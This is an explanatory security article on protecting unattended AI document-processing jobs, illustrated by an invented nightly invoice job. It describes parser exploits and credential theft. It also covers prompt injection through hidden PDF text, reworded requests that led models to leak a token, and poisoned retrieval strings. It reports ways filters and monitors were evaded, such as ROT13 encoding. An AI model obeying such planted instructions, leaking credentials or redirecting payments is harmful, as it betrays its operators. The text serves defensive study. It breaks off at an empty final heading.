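# Credentials, sandboxes and limits on authority for unattended AI jobs that read untrusted files

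## What an unattended document job is and what an attacker wants from it

An unattended job is an automated process in which an AI model reads input, and may act on it, with no person watching each step. Organisations use them to sort mail, screen job applications, check proposed software changes and book invoices. A schedule or an incoming message starts the job. A program then opens the files, sends their contents to the model and carries out any actions specified in the model's answer.

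The files often come from strangers, and the job holds its owner's keys, data and permissions while it reads them. A hostile file is one that someone wrote to make the job do something the owner does not want. How much harm it can do depends mostly on what the job can access at the time.

### One invoice, from mailbox to ledger

Suppose a company books 2,000 emailed supplier invoices every night. The company and its figures are invented, and the design is deliberately careless. One program does all the work on an office server, starting at 1 a.m., when nobody is there. One of the emails is from a packaging supplier and has a PDF invoice for €1,840 attached.

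The program fetches the message with a mailbox token, which is a bearer credential. A credential is anything that proves to a service that it should allow a request. A bearer credential works for whoever holds it, so the mail server cannot distinguish the job from a thief with a copy. This token permits both reading and sending because the job sometimes replies to a supplier with a question. Commercial products start in much the same way. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes a background task that continuously monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices.

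The parser, the program that turns a file format such as PDF into text or images, runs next. It is the first code to interpret the bytes of the sender's PDF, and here it runs in the same process as everything else, with the same memory and permissions. That process also holds the key the job uses to call the model, stored in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system hands to a program at start-up. Environment variables keep keys out of the source code, but any code in the process can read them, so they are an obvious place to look for keys. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether code running on their own company's platform could find a credential by searching the names and values of its environment variables and a dozen well-known file paths.

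The program then assembles a prompt from the company's instructions, the invoice text and the supplier's record. It sends the prompt over the network to the provider, the company whose model the job calls. The request carries a static key, a bearer credential that stays valid until someone revokes it. The supplier's record comes from a table that the program loaded in full at the start of the run, so every other supplier's bank details and prices are also in memory.

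The model answers with a tool call, a structured message that names a function and gives values for its arguments. The model executes nothing itself; the program around it receives the call and either runs the function or refuses. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into those that retrieve information and those that change something. This job has both kinds. The model can look up a supplier, post a ledger entry, update a supplier's details (for example, when the supplier changes banks) and email a supplier a question. For the packaging invoice, the model requests a ledger entry of €1,840, and the program posts it with the job's ledger login. A separate payment run later sends the money to whatever bank account the supplier's record shows.

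A more careful company would run all this inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, system functions and network addresses a program can reach. It would also restrict egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox, to an allowlist, which is a list of permitted destinations or actions, with everything else refused. The example job has no sandbox and no allowlist.

Microsoft's real product is much more restricted than the example. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent has its own user identity, processes up to 100 emails a day and writes only drafts. A person must approve any new supplier and any conversion of a draft into a purchase invoice. The example job handles twenty times as many messages and posts without human approval.

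Software projects run the same kind of job on machines called runners. The file from a stranger may be a proposed code change or a bug report.

### The attacker's position

The attacker can only send an invoice. He has no account at the company, cannot alter the program and never addresses the model directly. Kim and colleagues call this attacker an external adversary, the most constrained of their three kinds, and consider him highly realistic. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) likewise describes an adversary who controls content but not code.

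An attacker who controls only a file's content can attack the job in two ways. The file can exploit a flaw in the parser to run the attacker's code in the parser's process. That code can read whatever the process can read, which here means the provider key, the mailbox token, the ledger login and the supplier table, and the attack doesn't need to involve the model. The file can also carry a prompt injection, which is text that the model follows as if its operator had written it. This gives the attacker access only to what the model can see and call, namely the prompt and the four tools.

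An attacker can also falsify the invoice itself, printing their own bank account number in place of the supplier's. This requires neither a software flaw nor a hidden instruction. Kim and colleagues list it separately, as malicious data injection, and give attacker-supplied values for sensitive financial parameters as an example. Resistance to prompt injection would not help, because a model that ignored every instruction in the file could still copy the wrong account number.

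To find the weak points in such a program, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, examine each boundary where untrusted input meets privileged code. They ask what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component sits in between. At the posting step of the invoice job, a supplier name and an amount cross the boundary, and a write to the ledger follows. The component in between is the code that receives the tool call, which in the example checks only that the function exists and that the amount is a number. Zhang and colleagues studied agents that people install on their own computers, where every stage runs with the same privileges and no internal boundary contains a fault. The invoice job shares that layout, so an ordinary bug in any part of it can open a path from a stranger's PDF to the ledger.

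### Theft, and misuse without theft

An attacker may want a credential, data, or the use of the job's authority. Everything the example job holds is valuable both to an attacker who wants to steal it and to one who only wants to steer the job.

| What the job holds | What a stolen copy would allow | What steering the job could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Provider key | Model calls at the company's expense, from anywhere | Extra calls that run up the bill |
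| Mailbox token | Reading and sending the company's mail | A message from the company's own address |
| Ledger login | Posting from any machine that can reach the ledger | A false entry, posted by the job itself |
| Supplier table | Knowledge of rivals' prices and bank details | A changed bank account, and the next payment to it |

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sorts security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. An attacker can use a stolen credential to cause any of them. Denial of use is the crudest. A file that crashes the program at invoice 40 leaves 1,960 invoices unbooked, but somebody will notice in the morning.

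Steering is the easiest case to overlook. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated it with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, connected to a mock payment system. A fixed output, used in place of a compromised model's answer, called for changing a merchant's payout account to the attacker's, and the toolkit's normal machinery made the change. No key left the machine, and the request came from the right program. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026), a study of malicious add-on instructions for agents, describes the same situation: the attacker needs no extra privileges because the agent's existing authority is enough. Hiding the keys better would therefore prevent key theft but not the payout fraud. Kenney and colleagues, whose own product keeps keys away from agents, acknowledge this limitation.

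### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Computer security had names for these problems long before language models. Least privilege, in Saltzer and Schroeder's wording, means that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs that must be audited when a privilege is misused. Their paper opens with the example of an airline. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, but the airline may not want him to print the whole passenger list. The invoice job likewise needs only one supplier's record at a time, but its owner has given it the whole table.

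Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The invoice program breaks this rule if it confirms at one in the morning that it may use the ledger and then lets 2,000 writes through without checking again. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five partner agencies, warns that when a system evaluates permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow". Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit and found that all three control which tools a model may call, but none checks by default whether a particular call with its particular values is permissible. Developers can add such a check.

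Complete mediation also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which is harder in an AI job. The program that receives a tool call can identify the model as its source, but it cannot determine whether the call was prompted by the company's instructions or by text in a PDF.

That confusion also has a name, from Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. It tells a "nearly true story" about a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was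 lost. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to specify which master's authority to use for which file.

Hardy also points out that the code was correct when written and became wrong when someone added the licence. A job that only summarises invoices becomes wrong in the same way when its owner connects it to the ledger, even if the prompt stays the same. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the customer's own output file, and a file name alone would carry no authority.

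Writers on AI agents use "confused deputy" in a narrower and a wider sense. In the narrower sense, defined in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), a user is not permitted to access a resource, but an agent that is permitted accesses it on the user's behalf. The paper's example is an employee who has no right to see the salary database but gets the figures by asking an agent that does. This definition doesn't fit the invoice job, because the user who started the run is the company, which has a right to its own ledger, and the supplier only wrote a file. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* also applies the term to cases where outside content influences how an agent uses authority that its user properly gave it, and this wider sense is the useful one here.

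David C relies on the same sense in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He argues that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it draws no firm line between instructions and data. He wants designers to assume the worst case, that anyone who can inject text has direct access to the tools. In the example job, designers would therefore treat anyone who sends an invoice as able to edit supplier bank accounts.

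### What changes when nobody is watching

A clerk who booked the packaging invoice by hand might notice a new account number and phone the supplier to check. The job won't do this unless someone programs it to, and its logs may not reveal the fraud afterwards. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an attacker uses an over-privileged procurement agent to modify contracts and approve payments. The audit logs record these as the actions of a trusted agent, which delays detection. In the packaging example, the company might not learn of the fraud until the real supplier complains about not being paid.

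A clerk glancing over a document may catch less than one would hope when the planted text looks ordinary. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) reports a study in which none of 15 participants detected malicious instructions planted in software documentation. The group was small and the task was different, and a clerk who knows the suppliers has clues that a reader of installation notes lacks.

The risk grows with the number of files a job processes. If one file exploits a parser flaw, any copy of it probably will too, and code that takes over the process at invoice 40 can read the 1,960 that follow. Prompt injection is less predictable, but an attacker can easily try again. Suppose an injected text succeeds one time in a hundred and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in a hundred invoices is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since a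 text that fails once may well keep failing, but an attacker can reword it between nights. David C expects attackers to need this kind of refinement and recommends logging failed tool calls as an early sign of it, though this only helps if someone reads the log.

The job also holds credentials, which must work with no person present. When an employee signs in, a service can ask for a second proof of identity, such as a passkey, which Microsoft says blocks more than 99.2% of account-compromise attacks. Microsoft now requires this second proof from people who administer its Azure cloud. It exempts workload identities, the accounts that belong to programs, and advises against running automation under a person's account. The exemption is unavoidable because a program cannot perform the second step. Microsoft adds that workload identities often have no formal lifecycle, so nobody reliably retires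 them, and that they need to store their credentials somewhere. The invoice job must be able to use its mailbox token, provider key and ledger login by itself at one in the morning, so any code that gains control of its process can use them too.

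## Files that attack the program opening them

The packaging supplier's PDF looks to a clerk like one page with a total at the bottom, but the parser treats it as a container. A PDF can hold compressed images, fonts, attachments and a form written in XML, a text format that labels data with named tags. Each kind of content needs its own decoder. An email can contain another email with its own attachments. Apache Tika, an open-source parser built into many search and document systems, extracts text from over a thousand file types, which gives an attacker a great deal of code to probe with a hostile file.

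Many formats also let a file refer to things outside itself. A web page can name an image to download, an XML form can name a file to include, and every attachment has a name that its sender chose. If the parser acts on such a reference without checking it, the sender is in effect using the company's permissions, as the customer did with Hardy's compiler.

Apache Tika's *Security Model* states that Tika is not a security boundary, because it relies on many third-party format libraries that may contain undiscovered flaws. The document advises users to assume that a hostile file may crash, hang or take over the parsing process. It also warns that an attacker can craft a file to defeat type detection, so a rule such as "accept only PDFs" may not stop hostile files from reaching the other decoders.

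### A PDF form that reads the server's files

A flaw in how Tika handles forms inside PDFs is listed as CVE-2025-66516 in the public CVE catalogue of known software flaws. These forms can use XFA, an XML format. An XML document can define an entity, a short name that stands for a longer piece of text, and the definition can point to text in another file or at a network address. A program that reads untrusted XML should refuse to fetch text from outside the document, but the affected versions of Tika fetched it.

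An attacker puts a form in an ordinary-looking PDF, and the form contains an entity that points to a file on the server. When Tika opens the PDF, it passes the form to its XML parser. The parser opens the file with the job's permissions and replaces the entity with the file's contents. If the entity points to a network address instead, the parser sends a request there. According to Akamai's *CVE-2025-66516*, a company that uses Tika to process uploaded PDFs could expose internal files or make unintended requests this way.

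An attacker who gets the parser to read a file still has to get the contents out, because the sender of an invoice doesn't normally see the text that the parser extracts. In the example job, that text goes into the model's prompt, and the model can email suppliers, so a prompt injection in the same PDF could ask the model to include the stolen lines in a question to the "supplier". The attacker may not need the model if the XML reader can be made to send the data to an outside server.

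### An attachment name that leaves its folder

Unstructured is an open-source library that turns documents into text for AI systems. *DESTRUCTURED* (Attias, 2026) explains CVE-2025-64712, a flaw that Attias's team at the security company Cyera found in how the library handled messages saved in Microsoft Outlook's .msg format. The library saved each attachment in a temporary folder before extracting its text, and it chose the save location by joining the folder's path to the attachment's original name. Operating systems read two dots in a path as "go up one folder", so a name containing them could lead out of the temporary folder. An attacker could therefore write a file with contents of their choice anywhere the process was allowed to write.

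An attacker who can write files can usually run code too. The maintainers' advisory, OSV's *GHSA-gm8q-m8mv-jj5m* (2026), lists configuration files, scheduled tasks and Python packages among the useful targets to overwrite. If the invoice program can write to the folder that holds its own code, a hostile attachment could replace part of that code. The server would then run the attacker's version at 1 a.m. the next night, with every key loaded.

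The flaw matters only when the user has told the library to process attachments. The advisory suggests switching that option off until the update is installed, but a job whose invoices arrive as attachments needs it on. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29780* (2026) records the same mistake in the official example script of another email parser, eml_parser. Developers might well have copied that code into their own programs.

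### A supplied address that fetches internal pages

Some suppliers email a link to an invoice instead of a file. A program that downloads whatever the link points to may be open to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker couldn't reach directly. For example, the office server may be able to open an internal page without a password, even though the page can't be reached from the internet.

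Unstructured had this flaw too. Three of its functions accept a web address and download the page before extracting its text. OSV's *CVE-2026-71428* (2026) explains that they did not check which machine the address belonged to. An attacker who controlled the address could point it at a service on the same machine, another internal server or a cloud credential service, and the library returned the response as document text. Some internal services also act on a simple page request, so the attacker could cause changes as well as read data.

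Checking the link before the download would not have been enough, because a harmless-looking address can redirect the program to an internal one. With DNS rebinding, an attacker can also make a domain name resolve to a harmless machine when the program checks it and to an internal machine a moment later, when the program connects. The program therefore has to check every redirect and the address it finally connects to.

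An attacker can exploit this flaw only if the program passes an address they supplied to one of the three functions. A PDF attachment alone is not enough. The example job as described only opens attachments, so it would be exposed only if someone added a feature for following invoice links.

### Severity scores and known attacks

CVSS, the usual scheme for scoring software flaws, runs from 0 to 10 and involves judgement. The Apache Software Foundation gives the Tika flaw 8.4 in the official catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025). OSV's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025), from a database of open-source flaws, lists 9.8, and SecurityWeek reported a score of 10. The 8.4 and 9.8 ratings differ only in whether the attack counts as local to the machine or as coming over a network. The network rating seems the better fit for a job that opens whatever arrives by email.

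The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds notes on exploitation to many catalogue entries. MITRE's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026) has one for the Outlook flaw. CraftedSignal's *Server-Side Request Forgery in Unstructured URL Partitioning* (2026) reports whether CISA had added the newest of the three flaws to its separate list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

| Flaw | Affected versions | Score | Fixed in | Known exploitation |
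|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tika, CVE-2025-66516 | Core 1.13 to 3.2.1; PDF module 2.0.0 to 3.2.1; older combined parser module from 1.13 until 2.0.0 | 8.4 or 9.8 | 3.2.2 | Demonstration code, no attacks noted (January 2026) |
| Unstructured, CVE-2025-64712 | All before 0.18.18 | 9.8 | 0.18.18 | None noted (February 2026) |
| Unstructured, CVE-2026-71428 | 0.4.7 until 0.24.0 | 9.3 | 0.24.0 | Not on CISA's list (September 2026) |

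These notes are weak evidence that nobody has used the flaws. Two of the notes are at least ten months old, and a parser that copies a secret into its output may leave nothing unusual in a log. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-71428* also describes a working demonstration of the web-address flaw, which an attacker could build on.

### From a file or an address to a credential

A flaw that lets attackers read files can expose credentials if one of those files contains a key. Developers often keep keys in a settings file, usually named .env, which a program loads into its environment variables at start-up. An attacker who can guess the file's location can use the flaw to read it. Linux also presents each process's environment variables as a file. An XML reader would normally reject that file because its entries are separated by a character that XML forbids, but a simpler file-reading flaw can still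 expose it. SecurityWeek described one such flaw in Chainlit, a framework for AI chat applications. The security firm Zafran found that attackers could use it to obtain environment variables, which may include API keys and other credentials.

Request forgery can also expose credentials. A program on a rented cloud machine often needs to use other cloud services, such as file storage. So that the owner doesn't have to store a key on the machine, the cloud company runs a metadata service, a small web service that programs on the machine can reach at a fixed address, usually 169.254.169.254. Among other things, it provides temporary credentials for the role the owner has assigned to the machine. The older version of Amazon's service gives them to any program on the machine that requests them. If a hostile file or link can make the parser send that request, and the parser puts the response in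 its output, the attacker may be able to collect the credentials. The example company's office server has no such service, but the job would gain this exposure if the company moved it to a rented cloud machine.

Attackers have tried this through Pandoc, a document converter that by default can download resources a web page refers to. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-51591*, a frame embedded in the page can point to the metadata address, so that Pandoc fetches the response and may place it in the converted document. In *IMDS Abused*, Wiz reports finding attackers who used this method against a popular web service. Ampcus Cyber's *SSRF Flaws in Pandoc and ClickHouse Enabled IMDS Abuse* reports that the attempt failed because the service used version 2 of Amazon's metadata service. In that version, a program must obtain a session token, using a different kind of request from a page download,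 and attach the token to its next request. An attacker who controls only the address Pandoc downloads from cannot do that, but one who can run code on the machine can.

An earlier group had more success in June 2021, when it used a request-forgery flaw in Adminer, a database administration program, to take a victim's Amazon keys and then steal data, according to Mandiant.

The Pandoc flaw has a score of 3.7 in OSV's *CVE-2025-51591* (2025), far below the three flaws in the table, yet it is the one with a documented attack. A company that patched strictly in order of score would have fixed it last. The permissions of the machine's role are probably a better guide to urgency, since a stolen credential for a role with very few permissions is of little use to an attacker.

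### Files that exhaust the machine

An attacker who only wants to stop the job has an easier task and can send a decompression bomb, a small file that unpacks into a very large amount of data. Compression replaces repetition with short instructions, and the method used in ZIP files and many PDFs can shrink very repetitive data by a factor of about 1,000. A 10-megabyte attachment can therefore unpack to around 10 gigabytes. Word and Excel documents are ZIP archives, so a company that blocks ZIP attachments still accepts the format. Nesting archives inside one another can multiply the expansion.

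XML allows something similar without compression. If an entity consists of ten copies of a second entity, which consists of ten copies of a third, and so on for ten levels, a few lines expand to ten billion copies of the original text. Censys' *December 8 Advisory* lists resource exhaustion as a possible effect of the Tika form flaw.

Other files trap the parser in a loop or crash it. Apache Tika's list of past flaws includes an endless loop in its Photoshop parser and a crash from crafted compressed files. A limit on the length of the extracted text would not stop a loop that produces no text. Apache Tika's *Security* says that limits of this kind restrict what a parse produces, not the work it does to produce it. Memory and time need their own limits, and so does disk space, because a library may write large temporary files while unpacking a document.

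Tika's maintainers treat a crash as an ordinary bug when an application runs the parser inside its own process, as the invoice job does. They fix such bugs but do not publish them as vulnerabilities, so a company that follows only security notices may never hear of them. Tika's guidance is to parse in a separate process and have the calling program retry a failed file or record it and move on. If the invoice job cannot skip a failed file, it could crash at invoice 40, restart, and crash there again.

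### A video decoder inside a model server

Files can also attack the software that runs the model. Companies use the open-source program vLLM to serve language models from their own machines, and some of those models accept images and video. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes an attack that combines two flaws in how vLLM handled images and video.

The second flaw is in a decoder for the JPEG2000 image format, which could write past the end of the memory set aside for a picture. An attacker who controls what is written there can sometimes make the program run new instructions. Operating systems make this harder by placing a program's memory at random addresses, but the first flaw removed most of that protection. When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned an error message that included a memory address, which cut the attacker's search from about 4 billion guesses to about 8. A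 malicious video could then run commands on the server, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), which gives the combination a severity score of 9.8. The combination affected vLLM versions from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, and CISA had noted no exploitation in February 2026.

The invoice company sends its documents to a provider, so the provider has to protect the decoders on its own servers. A company that hosts its own model takes on that responsibility and may not know which decoders it has. OX Security traced the JPEG2000 flaw to FFmpeg, a video library bundled inside OpenCV, the image library that vLLM used to decode video.

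### Why patching is necessary and insufficient

Once a flaw is public, attackers can look for machines that still have it, and updating is the only way to remove it. But a company can install an update and remain exposed, as the Tika form flaw shows. *CVE-2025-54988* (Allison, 2025), the Tika project's notice of 20 August 2025, named the PDF module as the affected component and recommended version 3.2.2. The faulty code was actually in Tika's core, a separate component that the PDF module calls. Anyone who updated the PDF module but kept an older core still had the flaw.

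*CVE-2025-66516* (Allison, 2025) corrected the August notice on 4 December, 106 days later. It also covered the 1.x versions, in which the PDF code was in a module with a different name. Until then, a scanner that compared installed components with the August notice could have passed a vulnerable system. Users of Tika 2.x had to move to a new major version to get the fix, because the project had ended the 2.x line, along with support for Java 8, in May 2025.

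Other products contain their own copies of a parser, and their users have to wait for those vendors to patch them. Tenable's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) links to reports of separate Tika patches from Atlassian and from Adobe for its ColdFusion server. The toolkits LangChain and LlamaIndex also call Unstructured for developers. Attias notes that this makes the affected applications hard to count, and a developer who never chose Unstructured may not think to check its version.

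Notices can also arrive long after the fix. Unstructured released a corrected version on 7 November 2025, nine days after Attias's team reported the attachment flaw, but did not publish the details until 3 February 2026. The company told the researchers it was waiting for large customers to update their own installations. Smaller users had no public warning in the meantime, although anyone could have compared the old and new versions of the open-source code to work out what had changed.

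Even a prompt and complete update removes only known flaws. Unstructured 0.18.18 fixed the attachment flaw but still contained the web-address flaw, which dated from 2023. Tika 3.2.2 fixed the PDF flaw but still contained one in its parser for ISA-Tab, a format for scientific data. A file name inside an ISA-Tab dataset could make Tika copy other files from the server into the extracted text (Allison, 2026, *CVE-2026-66755*). That flaw had been present since version 1.8, and version 3.3.2 fixed it in July 2026.

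The software the parser runs on also needs updates. Tika 4.0.0, released in August 2026, requires Java 17 or later. In November, *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reported attempts to exploit a flaw in Java itself, though no successful attack was confirmed. Akamai lists Java 17.0.6 and later as affected, so a company could run the newest Tika on a vulnerable version of Java.

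Tika's maintainers test new releases on about 2 million files and use automated tools to search for flaws. They still recommend a sandbox, network isolation and least privilege for anyone who parses untrusted files.

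## Files that give instructions to the model

Even a fully patched parser can't stop an attack written into the text of an invoice. The model receives the company's instructions and the invoice text as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Special tokens can mark where each part begins, and providers train their models to give the company's instructions priority, but the models learn that priority from examples, and no separate mechanism enforces it. By contrast, a programmer can send a database a query and a customer's name separately, and the database will never execute the name as a command.

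The company also cannot tell the model to ignore every instruction in a document, because genuine invoices contain many, such as a date to pay by, a reference to quote or an address for questions. The job has to act on some of these and disregard others, and a well-made prompt injection resembles the ones it should act on.

### What text extraction throws away

A PDF page is largely a list of commands that set a font, size, colour and position and then draw characters. One setting makes the characters invisible, which has legitimate uses such as placing searchable text behind a scanned page. A person sees the rendered page, but a typical text extractor keeps only the characters. The model therefore receives white text on a white background, text in a microscopic font and text beyond the edge of the page in the same form as visible text.

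Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, tested whether software can catch such text while the evidence still exists. They generated 4,983 one-page documents, including invoices and receipts, then made copies with hidden instructions and harmless variants for comparison. The full set has 29,322 files, and 9,774 of them contain an injection. The hidden text varied in position (off the page, near the margin or inside it), in appearance (invisible, tiny, white or low-contrast) and in whether it was in a new block of drawing commands or an existing one. Some files split the message into fragments or spelled it out in an acrostic. Before accepting a file, the researchers checked that the planted text could be read in the raw drawing commands, ran extraction libraries such as pdfplumber on the file, and rendered the page to confirm that the text stayed hidden.

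The experiment measures detection only. No model acted on the files, so the results give no rate at which hidden instructions succeed.

PromptGuard, a text classifier from Meta, used only the extracted text and detected 25% of the injected files. Two classifiers that used only the drawing commands also did poorly. The best detector used both and detected 971 of 973 injected files, with 78 false alarms among 1,946 harmless ones. At that rate, the company's 2,000 nightly invoices would raise about 80 false alarms. The true number could be much lower, because the detector's 95.9% accuracy on injected files and their harmless matched variants implies that nearly all the false alarms came from those variants rather than from untouched documents.

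Another classifier scored perfectly from the text alone, but it had learned to spot markers that the researchers had put around the planted text. That is a good reason to distrust a vendor's perfect score on its own test files. The best detector also had trouble with unfamiliar tricks. When its training included no acrostics, it rated the injected file as more suspicious than its harmless twin only 42% of the time, worse than chance. Thienpreecha and Subramanian did not test scanned documents or attackers who adapt to the detector.

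An attacker has less need to hide the text when a job runs unattended, because nobody looks at the page, but might still hide it in case a clerk opens the invoice later. The company could defeat most hiding methods by rendering each page and sending the model an image of it, but the model would still receive any instruction that is visible on the page.

### Requests that pass for part of the task

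In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) report that whether a visible instruction works depends mostly on its wording. They gave models a harmless task, summarising a web page, and put a fake session token in the prompt with an order to send it to only one trusted address. The attacker controlled only the page. The tools were mock-ups that recorded what the model tried to send, so nothing could leak. Each trial paired a clean page with a poisoned one, and the attack succeeded only if the model protected the token when reading the clean page and tried to leak it when reading the poisoned one.

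Ten kinds of plainly worded attack all failed against OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers then rewrote one of them seven ways. Some versions presented the token as a value the request needed in order to work, such as an integrity check. Others used an outside address that resembled the trusted one. Obeying had the same effect in every version, but two of the rewrites succeeded in all 20 trials. The averages in the right-hand column below include the original wording and the seven rewrites.

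| Model | Leaks, ten plain attacks | Leaks, rewritten attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

The confidentiality rule did little to stop GPT-4o from leaking the token. When Rahman and Kim removed the rule, the model still leaked nothing to the plain attacks, and its leak rate on the rewritten pages rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, less than the variation between identical runs. The rewritten pages apparently worked because the model treated the request as a routine step in its task rather than as disclosing a secret, not because they persuaded it to break the rule. Pages that openly called the token a credential got nothing, so the model's caution seems to have depended on the attacker's wording.

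An attack takes less effort when the attacker starts from a page that already works. Five paraphrases of one successful page had success rates from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. An attacker who picked three of them at random would have had a 96% chance of including one that worked. But thirteen pages written from scratch around new pretexts failed in all 130 trials. Other attackers can therefore benefit from a working page by reusing it with small changes.

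The table is a poor guide to the leak rate of a model bought today. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the newest of the six models, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 7B, came out in September 2024. The test also allowed the model only one step. When Rahman and Kim tried several of the pages on the ChatGPT product, which puts further protections around the model, it leaked in none of 48 trials. That result is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 7%, and they could not tell which protection was responsible. The table does give a reason to doubt any resistance score from a fixed list of crude attacks, since GPT-4o had a perfect score on one such list.

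### Whether the model ever reads the planted text

The example job opens every attachment it receives, so an attacker knows a malicious file will be opened. Many other systems search a large collection of documents and show the model only the best matches. An embedding model turns the question and each document into lists of numbers, and the system retrieves the documents whose numbers are most similar to the question's. A planted document can do harm only if it matches a question well enough to be retrieved.

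Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured how much protection this gives. They used 11 public collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents, and added one malicious document for each question. Without special preparation, the malicious document never reached the top five results. They then added a short string of tokens to the start of the document. To find the string, they tried thousands of random candidates, kept those that brought the document closest to the question, and generated similar candidates, repeating the process for 30 rounds. Ten tokens were usually enough for nearly perfect retrieval. Two of the harder collections needed about 15 tokens to reach retrieval rates that typically exceeded 80%.

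The search cost as little as $0.21 per question and required only ordinary paid access to the embedding model. In over 80% of end-to-end trials, one poisoned email among many genuine ones on the same subject caused a group of GPT-4o agents to send out SSH keys, which allow remote logins to other machines.

The attacker has to guess the question, and knowing the embedding model helps. A string tuned on a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's, although strings tuned on OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the eight models in the study. An unattended job's questions are easier to guess than a human user's, because a program tends to build them from the same template every night. If the invoice company let its model search old correspondence for background on a supplier, an attacker could send a suitable email months ahead.

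### Filters, training and monitors

The simplest defence is a better-worded prompt. Rahman and Kim told GPT-4o not to sign, encode, log, append or transmit the token "in any form", and the rewritten attacks failed in all 120 trials. When they kept a list of forbidden acts but removed "in any form", the leak rate was 48.8%. The company should include a sentence like this because it is easy to add, but it would be rash to rely on its wording alone to keep the ledger safe.

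A second model can inspect each document before the first one acts on it. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o mini only whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 rewritten pages and no clean ones, though the same model had leaked the token on most of the 80 when asked to summarise them. Judging a text seems easier than resisting its instructions during another task. But the inspector's prompt described the exact behaviour the attacks were meant to cause, so its perfect score is an upper limit. In the invoice job, the inspector would also have to recognise requests to change a bank account, which real suppliers make too.

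Filters on the model's output have a different weakness, which is that they can miss a disguised token. A filter that searched outgoing requests for the token missed it when the attacker had asked the model to write it backwards. Rahman and Kim extended the filter to decode the disguises they had thought of, and after that no tokens leaked in those disguises. They then tried ROT13, a simple letter substitution they had left out, and the token got past the filter every time.

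Training can help a model resist the attacks that the training covers. SecAlign trains a model to ignore instructions in a channel reserved for untrusted text. In Rahman and Kim's tests, a Llama model with this training ignored a standard injection in all 20 trials, while the version without it followed the injection in all 20. The SecAlign model still leaked 32.5% of the time when given the rewritten requests to misuse a tool. Its developers had trained it on text tasks and not on tool use, so the method worked for its intended purpose but did not generalise to these attacks.

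#### Reading the model's internal state

A model may process a secret internally before it writes anything, and a monitor could in principle detect this no matter how the model disguises its output. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, built such a monitor for small open models. It uses activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer while it processes a prompt. The monitor compares activations from the last quarter of the layers with a baseline from 500 harmless prompts, and a small neural network classifies whether the difference suggests an attempt to get at a credential.

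Chauhan and Revankar's monitor reads the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, rather than at the credential. These models process text from left to right, so the activations at an early credential contain no trace of a malicious request later in the prompt.

On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the monitor scored an attack higher than a harmless prompt 99.8% of the time, compared with 73% for a plain search of the output. Its false-alarm rate was 1.5%, equivalent to 30 invoices in a night of 2,000. On a separate mix of public attacks, the monitor caught 88%. Adding honeytokens, which are fake credentials planted in the prompt as bait, and a score for gradual leaks raised this to 94%. If a prompt holds one real key and nine decoys, an attacker who cannot tell them apart and steals one key will take a decoy nine times out of ten.

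The invoice company could not use the activation monitor, because it calls its model over a provider's interface and has no access to the activations. Without that component, the system caught 71%. The score for gradual leaks covers one conversation at a time, so if the job starts a new conversation for each invoice, an attacker could spread a leak over several invoices without the total building up. Chauhan and Revankar also name credentials passed in the arguments of tool calls as a severe blind spot. Like hiding the keys, the monitor does not protect against payout fraud.

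### How well recent models resist

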